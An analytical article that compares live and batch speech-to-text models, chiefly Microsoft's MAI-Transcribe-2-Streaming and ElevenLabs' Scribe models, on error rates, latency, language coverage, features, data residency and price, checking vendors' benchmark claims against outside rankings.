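Within English, the leader can change with the type of recording. When Artificial Analysis launched the streaming index, Ink-2 was first overall but led only on the earnings calls. Scribe v2 Realtime, second overall, had the lowest error rate on speech to voice agents, and AssemblyAI's U3 Realtime Pro had the lowest on final transcripts of parliamentary speeches. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar split among batch models in February, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on the parliamentary speeches and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led on the other two sets. Microsoft's first place in October is also for the weighted average, so its model wasn't necessarily first on each set.

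The type of speech can affect accuracy far more than the choice between two good models. Superwhisper, a dictation app that offers Scribe v2, tested that model on eight sets of recordings. The error rate averaged 7.5%, compared with the 2.2% that Artificial Analysis measured in June. Superwhisper measured 2.8% on Australian English and 9.5% on spontaneous English, both from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, and 11.0% on the AMI recordings of meetings.

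Some of that spread may come from unreliable reference transcripts, a known problem with AMI. Superwhisper may also count errors by stricter rules. But scoring alone can't easily explain a difference of almost seven points between two sets from the same collection. Because the speakers in Artificial Analysis' private set read from prompts, Microsoft's error rate could be much higher on real telephone calls. Grok's could be too, and their order could change.

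WildASR would be a useful test of this for live models, since it separates the effects of noise and accents. Microsoft's published result is for MAI-Transcribe-2.5, which had the whole recording to work with. When a passing lorry drowns out a word, a live model may have to transcribe it before the rest of the sentence makes it obvious.

### Names and technical terms

A single error rate also doesn't show how well a model handles specialist vocabulary. Murphy gives the example of cycloserine, which treats tuberculosis, and cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. Confusing them would count as one error, so a general model could do so regularly and still lead the ranking. ElevenLabs says its healthcare model, Scribe v3 Medical, can tell the two apart.

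In the model card for MAI-Transcribe-2, Microsoft calls correct transcription of acronyms and names "very challenging". To help, it lets developers supply a list of the terms they expect. MAI-Transcribe-2.5 accepts up to 10,000 terms, but the streaming model doesn't accept any. For a pharmacy's telephone line, a live model with a slightly higher overall error rate and a list of drug names might well be more accurate.

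## How quickly the text arrives

Microsoft AI's product page uses the label "Latency (model inference)" for two different measurements. One is the time the batch model takes to process an hour of audio (ten seconds), and the other is the streaming model's delay in live speech (128 milliseconds).

### Three quantities called speed

| Quantity | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Matters most for |
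|---|---|---|---|
| Delay while talking | Someone says a word | The word appears on screen | Captions, dictation |
| Time to final transcript | The speaker stops | The final text arrives | Voice agents |
| Batch speed | A customer submits a recording | The whole transcript comes back | Archives, meeting records |

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In *Realtime API Transcription Feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer testing live transcription complained that partial transcripts bunched up near the end of a dictation. In one very long dictation, none appeared until the developer's software sent a command to commit the text. Such a model could have a very short time to final transcript and still be useless for captions.

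Artificial Analysis measures the speed of batch models by their speed factor, which is the length of the audio divided by the time the service takes to return the transcript. According to eWeek, MAI-Transcribe-2 had a median speed factor of 410.7, equivalent to transcribing an hour of audio in just under nine seconds, slightly better than Microsoft's own figure. A batch model can reach such rates because it has the whole recording and can work on many parts at once, whereas a live model receives audio only in real time, however fast its processors are.

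The speed factor is misleading for short clips, because much of the delay comes from connecting, uploading and waiting for a free processor. At 410.7 times the speed of talking, a six-second request to a restaurant would take about 15 milliseconds, which would appear to beat almost any live model, but that calculation leaves out these steps. The batch model also can't start until the caller has finished. Microsoft promises builders of voice agents "2x lower latency" from its newest batch model, MAI-Transcribe-2.5, but bases its speed comparisons on the speed factor.

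### Why waiting improves accuracy

Suppose the restaurant's caller says, "There'll be fourteen of us." Halfway through the number, the model has received only "four". If it has to finalize the word then, it writes "four" and the restaurant lays a table for four. If it waits another quarter of a second, it receives "teen" and can write "fourteen".

Sometimes a model can't identify a word even from its complete sound. "Sale" and "sail" sound the same, so the model has to wait for later words, such as "ends on Friday" or "tore", to choose between them. A short wait gives the model the end of the current word, which helps with almost every word, while a longer wait adds the words that follow, which help with only some.

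A developer can deal with this by having the model wait for more audio before showing text, or show provisional text and correct it later, as Microsoft's streaming model does.

### Voxtral Realtime: a model with an adjustable delay

Mistral's paper *Voxtral Realtime* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how one of its live transcription models works, and measures how much accuracy improves when the model waits longer before producing text. Anyone can download the model.

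Many developers build live transcription by cutting the audio into short pieces and giving them to a model designed for finished recordings. Liu and colleagues object that such a model has learned to use the sound both before and after each word. In live use the later sound is missing, which makes the transcription worse as the delay gets shorter. This approach can also take a lot of computation, and a shorter delay increases it. Whisper-Streaming, which adapts OpenAI's Whisper model in this way, repeatedly transcribes the last few seconds of audio and stitches the overlapping results together, according to Kyutai, a French AI laboratory with a competing design. Kyutai reports that its own model can handle 400 live streams at once on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

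Mistral instead trained Voxtral Realtime for live speech from the start. Its audio encoder turns sound into a new set of numbers every 20 milliseconds, using only the current sound and up to 15 seconds of earlier sound. A small adapter then merges every four sets into one, which covers 80 milliseconds.

The last part, the decoder, writes the text. Mistral built it from one of its small language models, which could already predict fairly well which words tend to follow others. For every 80 milliseconds of audio, the decoder receives the merged numbers and the last item it produced, and outputs exactly one new item. That item can be a piece of a word, a marker that text is about to begin, or a blank that means "wait".

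The model learns when to wait from recordings in which every word has a timestamp. If a caller finishes saying "Tuesday" 1.2 seconds into a clip and the chosen delay is 480 milliseconds, the correct output is blanks until about 1.68 seconds, then the marker and the pieces of "Tuesday". After enough such examples, the model can time its output without a separate program to detect speech.

During training, Mistral varied the delay at random between 80 milliseconds and 2.4 seconds, in steps of 80 milliseconds, and gave the decoder the chosen value as an input. The same model therefore works at any of 30 settings, and a developer can choose one to suit the job. Liu and colleagues report these average error rates, with one of Mistral's batch models for comparison:

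| Delay | English, short clips | English, long recordings | FLEURS, 13 languages | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 ms | 9.95% | 9.29% | 10.80% | 19.22% |
| 480 ms | 8.47% | 7.73% | 8.72% | 15.24% |
| 960 ms | 7.94% | 7.13% | 7.70% | 11.99% |
| 2,400 ms | 7.72% | 6.93% | 6.73% | 10.47% |
| Batch model | 7.27% | 7.11% | 5.90% | 8.07% |

The first increase in delay improves accuracy by far the most. On FLEURS, going from 240 to 480 milliseconds cuts the error rate by 2.1 percentage points, or about 0.9 points per 100 milliseconds. Between 480 and 960 milliseconds, each extra 100 milliseconds cuts it by about 0.2 points, and beyond that by less than 0.1.

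On long English recordings, the streaming model matches the batch model with a delay of about one second. On the two multilingual tests, the batch model still does better even when the streaming model has a delay of 2.4 seconds, though the models differ in more than their delay.

A longer delay reduces errors more when the audio is noisy. When the delay rises from 240 milliseconds to 2.4 seconds, the error rate falls from 2.5% to 1.8% on clean audiobook readings and from 18.1% to 12.2% on CHiME-4, a set of noisy recordings.

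Mistral ran these tests itself, so the error rates aren't comparable with those in Artificial Analysis' ranking. The delays are settings inside the model, and a user would wait longer because the network and the computation also take time.

### How a delayed model catches up

A model can produce its final transcript quickly after the speaker stops, even if it runs much further behind while the person is talking. Once the speaker stops, the model has all the remaining audio and can process it faster than it was spoken. If a model runs half a second behind and processes that audio at four times the speed of speech, it would finish in 125 milliseconds, which is the wait Kyutai reports for its model.

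The same built-in delay probably explains an unusually large improvement reported in Artificial Analysis (2026), the company's June announcement of its streaming test. The error rate of Mistral's live model fell from 9.6% on the first partial transcript after the end of speech to 5.3% on the final one, while the average improvement across all models was only about 0.7 points. When the caller stops, a delayed model may not yet have written the last word or two, and each missing word counts as an error.

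### Longer waits for harder words

Voxtral Realtime applies one delay setting to every word. Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe, which Meta says led the streaming ranking on its release day, adjusts the delay word by word. Meta calls this "adaptive delay" in a statement quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe with native support for five Indian languages*. According to 9to5Mac, the model determines how long to listen before it commits each word, and can move quickly through easier speech.

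When transcribing "Book a table for Siobhan on Tuesday", for example, such a model might write "table" almost at once and wait longer before writing "Siobhan". Meta trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training rewards those that give good results. The reward presumably included the word error rate.

In Mistral's figures, raising the delay for every word from 960 milliseconds to 2.4 seconds gained only one percentage point on FLEURS, so most words evidently didn't need the extra time. A model that can identify the words that need it, and wait longer only for those, could get much of the benefit with a shorter average delay.

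Callers often end on something hard to transcribe, such as a surname or an account number, and a long wait for that text can lengthen the silence before the agent answers. Muse's average time to final transcript in Artificial Analysis' test was 0.16 seconds, so long waits at the end can't have been common in that test.

### What Microsoft has disclosed about its design

Microsoft has briefly outlined its first batch model. The Letter Two's *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Transcribe-1 Speech-to-Text Model That Tops Whisper, GPT, Gemini Flash* (2026) describes a text decoder based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and a "bidirectional" audio encoder. A bidirectional encoder uses the sound both before and after each moment, which suits a finished recording, but a live model can't use sound that hasn't arrived.

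Reports on MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming describe how it behaves but not how it was built. Le Fil IA calls it the real-time version of MAI-Transcribe-2, which could mean that Microsoft adapted the batch model or trained a new one for live speech. The two may share most of their components, or only some training data and a name. The reports also don't indicate whether the streaming model's delay is fixed, adjustable or adaptive.

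### The fastest models and the most accurate ones

Artificial Analysis measured 0.12 seconds to the first partial transcript for Microsoft's model and 0.13 seconds to the final one. The table ranks the model and its rivals by time to the final transcript, fastest first. The two Deepgram results date from June, and the others come from reports of the October launch.

| Model | Time to final transcript | WER | On the Pareto frontier? |
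|---|---|---|---|
| Deepgram Flux | 0.02 s | 7.4% | Yes |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Realtime | 0.06 s | 6.7% | Yes |
| Cartesia Ink-2 | 0.07 s | 4.0% | Yes |
| Cartesia Ink Preview | 0.11 s | 3.1% | Yes |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 0.13 s | 2.5% | Yes |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | 0.16 s | 3.1% | No |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | 0.49 s | 2.7% | No |

The Pareto frontier consists of the models in the table that make fewer errors than every faster model. Flux is on it because no model is faster. Nova-3, Ink-2, Ink Preview and Microsoft's model are on it because each takes a little longer than the one before and makes fewer errors.

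Muse, Grok and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime are not on the frontier of speed and accuracy because Microsoft's model is both faster and more accurate than each of them. Other models among the 38 that Artificial Analysis tested might belong on it.

The most accurate model is always on the frontier, however slow it is, so Microsoft's place there follows from its first place for accuracy. Its speed is more impressive. It reached a 2.5% error rate in 0.13 seconds, while Grok, the previous leader, took nearly four times as long for a slightly worse score. A developer who wants text even faster has to accept about a quarter more errors with Ink Preview, or about three times as many with Flux.

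李 points out that Ink Preview is about 20 milliseconds faster than Microsoft's model. That difference could come entirely from the network. A signal travels roughly 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a server 2,000 kilometres further away adds 20 milliseconds to the round trip. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that network delay is hard to standardize across companies. A customer in another city might find Microsoft's model faster than Ink Preview.

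That explanation is unlikely given how large Flux's lead is. Its 20 milliseconds include network time and leave very little for computation, so the model had probably computed most of its text before the caller stopped.

Cartesia may have changed how it balances Ink-2's speed against its accuracy. The model's error rate was higher in October, while its time to final transcript fell from 0.09 to 0.07 seconds over the same months. Shortening the model's wait would cause both changes, although a change in the network could also account for the 0.02 seconds.

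All these times are averages, which can hide long waits. If a model answered 95 calls in 0.08 seconds and five in 1.08 seconds, its average would be 0.13 seconds, but the five callers would notice the delay. Developers of voice agents therefore often look at the slowest few per cent of responses.

### "Just over 100 milliseconds"

Microsoft says the first partial text appears a little over 100 milliseconds after the model receives the audio, while the person is still talking, according to 李 and Le Fil IA. Huanqiu's *微软推出流式转录模型 MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming* (2026) gives the delay as "within 100 milliseconds", but it is probably less reliable, because it also gives the error rate of the first partial transcript as 2.8%, while the other reports give 2.5%.

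Microsoft's claim is plausible and close to the 0.12 seconds Artificial Analysis measured for the first partial transcript. But Artificial Analysis measures from the end of speech, while Microsoft measures from when audio reaches the model, which excludes the time audio takes to travel from the caller's microphone.

The claim probably means that each new piece of sound affects the text about a tenth of a second after it arrives. The text may still be wrong at that point, showing "four" for "fourteen", for example. The claim can't mean that a viewer sees the right word a tenth of a second after someone starts talking, because at 150 words a minute an average word takes 0.4 seconds to say.

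The 128 milliseconds on Microsoft's product page are harder to interpret. The label "model inference" suggests computing time without the network. Artificial Analysis' 0.13 seconds include the network and, before rounding, could be at most 135 milliseconds. If both figures measure the time to the same event, the network would have taken at most 7 milliseconds. That is possible over a short distance, since the developer on OpenAI's forum measured a round trip of about 4 milliseconds to OpenAI's nearest server. But it seems more likely that Microsoft put Artificial Analysis' result under a label that doesn't quite fit, or that the two figures measure different things and happen to agree.

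### Twice as fast as the closest competitor

Microsoft's most ambitious speed claim is that words appear about twice as fast as with its closest competitor. The claim is about the delay while someone is talking, as in live dictation and captions. The reports of these internal tests don't give the competitor's name, the recordings or any times in seconds.

Artificial Analysis's results can't confirm or refute the claim, because they cover only the time after speech ends. They also give it little support. If Microsoft's model takes 0.13 seconds, a competitor half as fast would take about 0.26. In the table, Muse is much faster than that, Grok is much slower, and Ink Preview is faster than Microsoft's model.

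"Closest" is also ambiguous. If Microsoft meant the competitor closest in accuracy, that would be Grok, whose final transcripts are slow, so a twofold advantage would be unsurprising. If it meant the next fastest model, the claim would be much stronger, because every other live model would have to take at least twice as long to show a word.

The result would also depend on whether Microsoft measured the time until any text appeared or until the correct word did. Suppose one model shows "four" after 0.1 seconds and corrects it to "fourteen" after 0.5, while another shows nothing until it writes "fourteen" after 0.4 seconds. The first model is four times as fast to show any text, but slower to show the correct word. A model that revises its guesses, as Microsoft's does, would look better if the measurement ended when any text appeared.

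A fair test would record when the speaker finished each word, when the word first appeared on screen and when it last changed. Anyone could check the claim with those times for several named models on the same recordings.

### What a tenth of a second is worth

Conversational systems aim to limit the silence before a reply to 500–800 milliseconds, according to Picovoice's *Speech-to-Text Latency*. Picovoice sells speech recognition that runs on the customer's own device, so it benefits if cloud services look slow, but its target is still useful for comparison. A tenth of a second is a fifth of 500 milliseconds and an eighth of 800.

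Take the restaurant's voice agent and allow it 800 milliseconds. Picovoice puts the time needed to detect that the caller has finished at 200 to 500 milliseconds, so suppose that this agent takes 200. Microsoft's transcription model adds 130. MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, which speaks the reply, adds another 150, going by the delay that Le Fil IA reports. That leaves 320 milliseconds for the language model to work out a reply and check Tuesday's bookings:

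800 − 200 − 130 − 150 = 320 milliseconds

If the agent used Grok, which takes 490 milliseconds compared with Microsoft's 130, it would exceed the limit by 40 milliseconds before the language model started. With Ink Preview, the language model would have 340 milliseconds instead of 320, a difference hardly any caller would notice. Choosing a fast model over Grok therefore matters much more to a voice agent than which fast model it uses.

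Acting on the first partial transcript after the caller stops wouldn't save much time either, since Microsoft's model delivers it only 0.01 seconds before the final one. Artificial Analysis suggests that first partials can be useful for simple tasks, such as understanding a "yes" or "no". To save substantial time with Microsoft's model, the agent would have to start work while the caller is still talking.

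Detecting the end of speech can affect the delay more than the choice of transcription model. If the restaurant's agent took 500 milliseconds instead of 200 to detect that a caller had finished, the language model would have only 20 milliseconds left. Shortening detection by 100 milliseconds would save five times as much time as switching from Microsoft's model to Ink Preview, but the agent might interrupt callers who had only paused.

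## Microsoft's and ElevenLabs' transcription models compared

ElevenLabs, which Mati Staniszewski co-founded and runs, was known for synthetic voices before it moved into transcription. Its first transcription model, Scribe, came out in February 2025 and transcribed finished recordings in 99 languages. The company promised a live version "soon" in *Meet Scribe* and released Scribe v2 Realtime on 12 November 2025. Scribe v2, the batch model, followed in January 2026.

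Scribe v2 Realtime was nearly eleven months old when Microsoft's streaming model beat it in October. ElevenLabs has since released Scribe v3 and Scribe v3 Live to succeed its two v2 models.

### Scribe v2 Realtime and Scribe v2

ElevenLabs' *Introducing Scribe v2 Realtime* reports a delay of under 150 milliseconds for the live model and 93.5% accuracy across 30 European and Asian languages. The model supports about 90 languages and can follow a speaker who switches between them. If the connection drops, it can use the earlier transcript as context when it resumes.

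Its most unusual feature is what ElevenLabs calls "negative latency". As Luke explained in *Show HN* (2025), a launch post by an ElevenLabs employee, the model predicts the next likely word before the speaker says it. That should work well for stock phrases, since "thank you very" is nearly always followed by "much". But it can't work for the detail that matters most to a restaurant taking a booking, because nothing in "Book a table for Tuesday at" indicates the hour. Such predictions also wouldn't help much on Artificial Analysis' test, which scores the text only after the speaker has stopped.

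Scribe v2 has more features. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Scribe v2* describes a batch model that labels speakers, timestamps each word, and marks sounds such as laughter and footsteps. It also detects 56 kinds of sensitive or personal detail, such as payment data, so that companies can remove them. Customers can supply a list of up to 100 words or phrases, which the model uses only where they fit the context. For example, a restaurant called Thyme could add its name to the list, and the model should still transcribe "What time do you close?" correctly.

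### Eleven fewer errors in a thousand words

In October, Artificial Analysis measured an error rate of 2.5% for MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming and 3.6% for Scribe v2 Realtime, according to 李. Microsoft's model made about 31% fewer errors:

(3.6 − 2.5) / 3.6 ≈ 0.31

At these error rates, Microsoft's model would make 25 errors in a 1,000-word call, which lasts about seven minutes, and ElevenLabs' would make 36. If errors fell at random, Microsoft's model would transcribe 84 out of 100 seven-word requests from callers without a mistake, and ElevenLabs' would transcribe 77. Both numbers would probably be somewhat higher, because errors cluster in difficult recordings.

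Chance might explain Microsoft's small lead over Grok, but its lead over Scribe v2 Realtime is too large for that. By the same rough calculation, the lead over Scribe is about 12 standard errors, and it would still be about four if clustering tripled the standard error.

Microsoft's model delivered the final transcript in 0.13 seconds and ElevenLabs' in 0.14. Rounding and network distance could account for the entire difference, so the two are equally fast for a voice agent.

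Scores on the separate sets of recordings would show whether Microsoft's advantage holds for speech directed at voice agents. For Scribe v2 Realtime, Artificial Analysis reported 2.8% on AA-AgentTalk in June and 3.64% overall. Since AA-AgentTalk makes up half the index, the model must have averaged about 4.5% on the parliamentary speeches and earnings calls.

The launch reports give no such breakdown for Microsoft's live model, but its overall score limits the possibilities. If it only matched ElevenLabs' error rate of 2.8% on AA-AgentTalk, it must have averaged 2.2% on the two public sets. Microsoft's batch model from June, MAI-Transcribe-1.5, averaged 2.8% on those sets even though it could use the audio that followed each word. Microsoft's live model was therefore probably more accurate than ElevenLabs' on speech to voice agents too, though perhaps by less than the index suggests. If it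 also averaged 2.8% on the public sets, its error rate on AA-AgentTalk would be 2.2%, and it would make six fewer errors per thousand words than ElevenLabs' model, rather than eleven fewer.

### The contest on finished recordings

When Artificial Analysis revised its batch transcription index in February 2026, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 came first with an error rate of 2.3%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was second with 2.9%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. Scribe v2 had an error rate of 1.6% on AA-AgentTalk. Its lead was narrower on the earnings calls, where its error rate was 4.1% and the next model's was 4.4%.

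Microsoft caught up over the next seven months. In April, Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) ranked Microsoft's first model fourth, with a 3.0% error rate and a speed of 69 times real time. In June, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 reached 2.4%, compared with 2.2% for Scribe v2, and ran four times as fast as its predecessor. MAI-Transcribe-2 lowered the error rate to 2.0% in September.

That is a lead of about two errors per thousand words, much smaller than the live model's lead of eleven. It is also less certain, because the Scribe v2 score dates from June and both scores are rounded, so the gap could be as small as 0.1 percentage points. Artificial Analysis has also moved its batch index from version 2.0 to version 2.2 since February. Microsoft AI said that MAI-Transcribe-2 was more accurate than Scribe v2 in Artificial Analysis' tests, so the order is probably right even if the gap is a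 different size.

In batch transcription, MAI-Transcribe-2 is seven times faster than Scribe v2, according to Microsoft AI, which cited Artificial Analysis. At the speed eWeek reported for Microsoft's model, an hour of audio takes about nine seconds, so Scribe v2 would need about a minute. That difference might matter to a company with 10,000 hours of old calls to transcribe, but it makes no difference to a caller waiting for a live agent.

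Comparisons of batch speed also go out of date quickly. In September, Microsoft AI said MAI-Transcribe-2 was 10 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe. In December, Microsoft said MAI-Transcribe-2.5 was twice as fast as MAI-Transcribe-2 but only "nearly 9x faster" than GPT-Transcribe. If all three statements are right, OpenAI's service must have become about twice as fast in three months. ElevenLabs could also have sped up Scribe v2 since September.

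### Scribe v3 Live and the missing comparison

ElevenLabs released Scribe v3 Live within six weeks of Microsoft's launch. ElevenLabs' *Speech to Text API* reports that the new model makes 43% fewer errors than Scribe v2 Realtime. If the same improvement held on Artificial Analysis' recordings, ElevenLabs' error rate would fall from 3.6% to about 2.1%, below the 2.5% that Microsoft's model scored in October.

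The improvement ElevenLabs reports may not carry over to Artificial Analysis's test. ElevenLabs measured it itself and doesn't say which recordings it used. The live results in ElevenLabs' *Speech to Text for Captions and Editable Transcripts* are also given as a "semantic word error rate", which presumably ignores mistakes that don't change the meaning, whereas Artificial Analysis counts a dropped "a" like any other missing word. A model can therefore improve a lot on one measure and less on the other.

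On that page, ElevenLabs says its new model makes fewer errors than every other live model it tested. Its chart includes five rivals, from Google, OpenAI, Deepgram, AssemblyAI and SpaceXAI. It leaves out Microsoft's streaming model, which had just taken first place in the best-known outside ranking, so the claim to be "most accurate" doesn't cover that model. There may be an innocent reason for the omission, such as ElevenLabs finishing its tests before October.

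The chart allows an indirect comparison through Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0. ElevenLabs measured error rates of 2.3% for Scribe v3 Live and 4.7% for Grok over 25 languages. Artificial Analysis found Grok only slightly less accurate than Microsoft's model in English. If the gap is as small in the other languages, Scribe v3 Live would easily beat Microsoft's model. But Grok might be much weaker outside English, and ElevenLabs chose the test.

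ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have responded directly to Microsoft's October announcement. The closest it has come is its own chart comparing the two companies' batch models, in which Scribe v3 has an error rate of 6.5% across 60 languages and Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 has 7.5%.

On 3 December, Microsoft responded to Scribe v3 with MAI-Transcribe-2.5, a batch model that Microsoft says is faster and more accurate than Scribe v3 on Artificial Analysis. This is the strongest evidence about the two newest batch models because an outside company ran the test. But Microsoft gives neither model's score, so the lead could be as small as the one in September.

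### Each company wins its own multilingual test

Artificial Analysis tests only English, so for other languages a buyer has to rely mainly on the companies' own results. Most of these come from FLEURS.

| Who ran the test | Type | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke, for ElevenLabs | Live | 30 | Scribe v2 Realtime 93.5% accurate, Gemini 2.5 Flash 91.4%, GPT-4o Mini Transcribe 90.7%, Deepgram Nova 3 85% |
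| Microsoft AI | Batch | 60 | MAI-Transcribe-2 has 5.2% WER and beats Scribe v2 |
| Mistral | Batch | 45 | MAI-Transcribe-2 beats Scribe v2 |
| ElevenLabs | Batch | 60 | Scribe v3 has 6.5% WER, MAI-Transcribe-2 has 7.5% |
| Microsoft | Batch | 64 | MAI-Transcribe-2.5 has 4.5% WER and beats Scribe v3 |

MAI-Transcribe-2's win over Scribe v2 is the best-supported result in the table, because Mistral found it too. Microsoft and ElevenLabs have since each beaten the other's latest model in their own tests, and Mistral's comparison doesn't include Scribe v3 or MAI-Transcribe-2.5.

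Microsoft AI and ElevenLabs also report different error rates for MAI-Transcribe-2. Microsoft AI gives 5.2% over 60 languages, and ElevenLabs gives 7.5%. ElevenLabs doesn't name its test, but it probably used the same recordings, because it reports a separate average over 102 languages, the number FLEURS covers.

Much of the difference could come from how each company counts errors. For MAI-Transcribe-2.5, Microsoft calculates an error rate for each sentence and then averages those rates. If a model makes one mistake in a five-word sentence and one in a twenty-word sentence, this method gives 12.5%, the average of 20% and 5%, whereas dividing the two mistakes by all 25 words gives 8%. Rules for spelling, numbers and punctuation can also change the scores. Microsoft left Serbian out of its average because some models write it in Cyrillic letters and others in Latin ones, and a correct transcript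 in the wrong alphabet would count as almost entirely wrong.

For the same reason, comparing Microsoft's 4.5% for MAI-Transcribe-2.5 with ElevenLabs' 6.5% for Scribe v3 doesn't establish that Microsoft's model makes 31% fewer errors. The two averages also cover different languages.

The batch results don't show which company is better at live transcription in languages such as Polish. ElevenLabs has published a multilingual score for Scribe v2 Realtime, but the models it was compared with date from 2025. Microsoft AI lists no such score for its streaming model.

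### Sixty languages or ninety

ElevenLabs supports more languages, but the extra ones seem to be much less accurate. Scribe v3 averages 6.5% over the 60 languages it shares with MAI-Transcribe-2 and 12.4% over 102. If ElevenLabs weights every language equally and the larger group includes the smaller one, the other 42 languages average about 21%:

(102 × 12.4 − 60 × 6.5) / 42 ≈ 20.8

That is roughly one error for every five words. ElevenLabs advertises support for "90+" languages, so some of those 42 may be ones it tested but doesn't officially support. A transcript with that many mistakes can still help someone search an archive, but letting an agent act on it would be risky.

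The difference in coverage hardly matters for common languages. AdTech Today's *ElevenLabs launches Scribe v2 Realtime* (2025), which reprints the company's press release, lists 11 Indian languages for the live model. Microsoft's streaming model supports all of them except Sindhi, and also supports Assamese. Microsoft's 60 languages also don't include Serbian, which the first Scribe model supported.

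### Features that don't carry over to live speech

Artificial Analysis' transcription rankings compare accuracy, speed and price. They don't cover most of the features developers can use, many of which Microsoft offers only in the batch version of its model.

| Feature | MAI-Transcribe-2 (batch) | MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | Scribe v3 (batch) | Scribe v3 Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 60 | 60 | 90+ | 90+ |
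| Speaker labels | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Word timestamps | Yes | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Custom vocabulary | Yes | No | Up to 1,000 terms | Yes |

The contrast is clearest in custom vocabulary. Microsoft's newest batch model accepts ten times as many custom terms as Scribe v3, but Microsoft's streaming model accepts none. A restaurant that wants its live agent to recognize the names of its dishes can give Scribe v3 Live a list. With Microsoft's streaming model, recognition depends on whether the language model that reads the transcript can interpret "brew shetta" as "bruschetta."

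Scribe v2 Realtime, the model Microsoft beat in October, was closer to Microsoft's in this respect. ElevenLabs did not list speaker labels or custom vocabulary among the model's key features at launch, although the batch model, Scribe v2, had both. A buyer who read only about Scribe v2 could easily have expected them in the live version.

ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 Live also includes turn detection, which detects when a caller has finished speaking. Good turn detection could save an agent far more time than the 10 milliseconds that separated the two companies' models in October, though Artificial Analysis' ranking may not reflect that saving.

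Both companies claim excellent results for speaker labels on finished recordings, again citing different tests. ElevenLabs says Scribe v3 has the lowest speaker error of any model it tested. Microsoft reports that MAI-Transcribe-2.5 placed third in DavidAI's ranking for speaker labels. It also reports second place on English meetings, behind Nvidia's Nemotron, on a measure that counts wrong words and wrongly assigned speakers together. Microsoft's claim is easier to believe because it is more modest and rests partly on an outside ranking.

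### Where the audio goes

A hospital or bank may have to rule out a model, however accurate, because of where the supplier processes and stores recordings. ElevenLabs lists data residency, which keeps a customer's data in a chosen region, for the European Union, India and Singapore. It also offers a zero-retention mode for sensitive work. When it launched Scribe v2 Realtime, it already offered that mode and residency in the EU and India.

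Microsoft's information is less specific. In the model card for MAI-Transcribe-2, which covers only the batch model, Microsoft AI names six server regions, three in the United States and one each in northern Europe, central India and Southeast Asia. Customers anywhere can use the model, and Microsoft routes their requests to those regions. A server in northern Europe doesn't guarantee that a European customer's audio stays there.

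On the product page for both versions, Microsoft promises to use uploaded audio only to make the transcript, but that promise applies to the free demonstration, which is restricted to personal use. A company that wants to use the streaming model for patients' calls would need to look in its Azure contract for the rules on storage and location.

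## The claim of 55% faster and 60% cheaper, and what the models cost

The 55% and 60% that Suleyman reportedly cited apply to Microsoft's text-to-speech model, MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, although the title of the company's announcement mentions only live transcription. According to 李, Microsoft says that the model's inference speed has risen by 55% and that it costs about 60% less than comparable models. Inference is the computing a trained model does each time someone uses it. 李 doesn't name ElevenLabs or any other rival when giving these figures. Only the cost figure is a comparison with other models. The speed figure has no stated baseline, so it could describe an improvement on Microsoft's own previous model.

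*MAI Voice 2.1*, Microsoft AI's product page for both speech models, gives a price and a delay for each model but doesn't repeat either percentage. The prices are enough for a reasonable check of the claim of 60% cheaper, but the delays are less useful for checking the claim of 55% faster.

### What 60% cheaper implies for generated speech

Developers of text-to-speech models usually charge by the character. Flash costs $15 per million characters, and the more expressive MAI-Voice-2.1 costs $22. ElevenLabs counts 1,000 characters as roughly a minute of speech, so Flash costs about 1.5 cents a minute. If the restaurant's agent uses Flash to end a thousand calls with "See you on Tuesday at seven.", which is 28 characters, those endings cost 42 cents in total.

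A model that is 60% cheaper than its rival costs 40% of the rival's price, so the rival's price would be:

$15 / 0.4 = $37.50 per million characters

Several products cost about that much. The table includes resale prices from LiveKit, which sells tools for building voice agents and gives access to other developers' models.

| Model and price list | Price per million characters | How much less Flash costs |
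|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Flash and Turbo, latest list | $40 | 62.5% |
| ElevenLabs Flash and Turbo, June 2026 | $50 | 70% |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2, latest list | $80 | 81% |
| Cartesia Sonic 3, through LiveKit | $50 or $37.50 | 70% or 60% |
| Deepgram Aura-2, through LiveKit | $30 or $27 | 50% or 44% |

ElevenLabs' Flash model is the obvious candidate for the comparison, since it also gives up some quality for speed. Flash costs $40, which makes Microsoft's model 62.5% cheaper, consistent with the claim of "about 60%".

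The dates make this match less certain. ElevenLabs charged $50 for the same models in June, according to Puter's *ElevenLabs API Pricing* (2026), and the list with the $40 price also includes Scribe v3, which ElevenLabs released after Microsoft's launch. If ElevenLabs cut its prices before October, the 60% claim fits the $40 price well. If it cut them afterwards, Suleyman could have claimed 70%, so he either understated the saving or had another rival in mind. Cartesia's Sonic 3 costs exactly $37.50 on the cheaper of LiveKit's two price plans, though Microsoft would more likely have used a rival's own list price than a reseller's.

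The 60% figure can't be a comparison with Microsoft's other speech models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* listed the previous Flash model at $15 in July, the same price as the current one, and Flash is only 32% cheaper than MAI-Voice-2.1.

"Cost" might also mean what Microsoft spends to run the model. In the July announcement, Microsoft AI said that the previous Flash model had cut graphics processor costs in its call centre product by up to 89%. But Microsoft presumably doesn't know what ElevenLabs spends on processors, so the comparison is more likely to be about prices.

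Very large customers may save nothing. In an older post announcing that it had halved the price of its Turbo models, ElevenLabs offered them from $50 per million characters on annual plans. It said the price could drop to $15 for companies with "ultra high volumes", which is the price Microsoft charges all customers for Flash.

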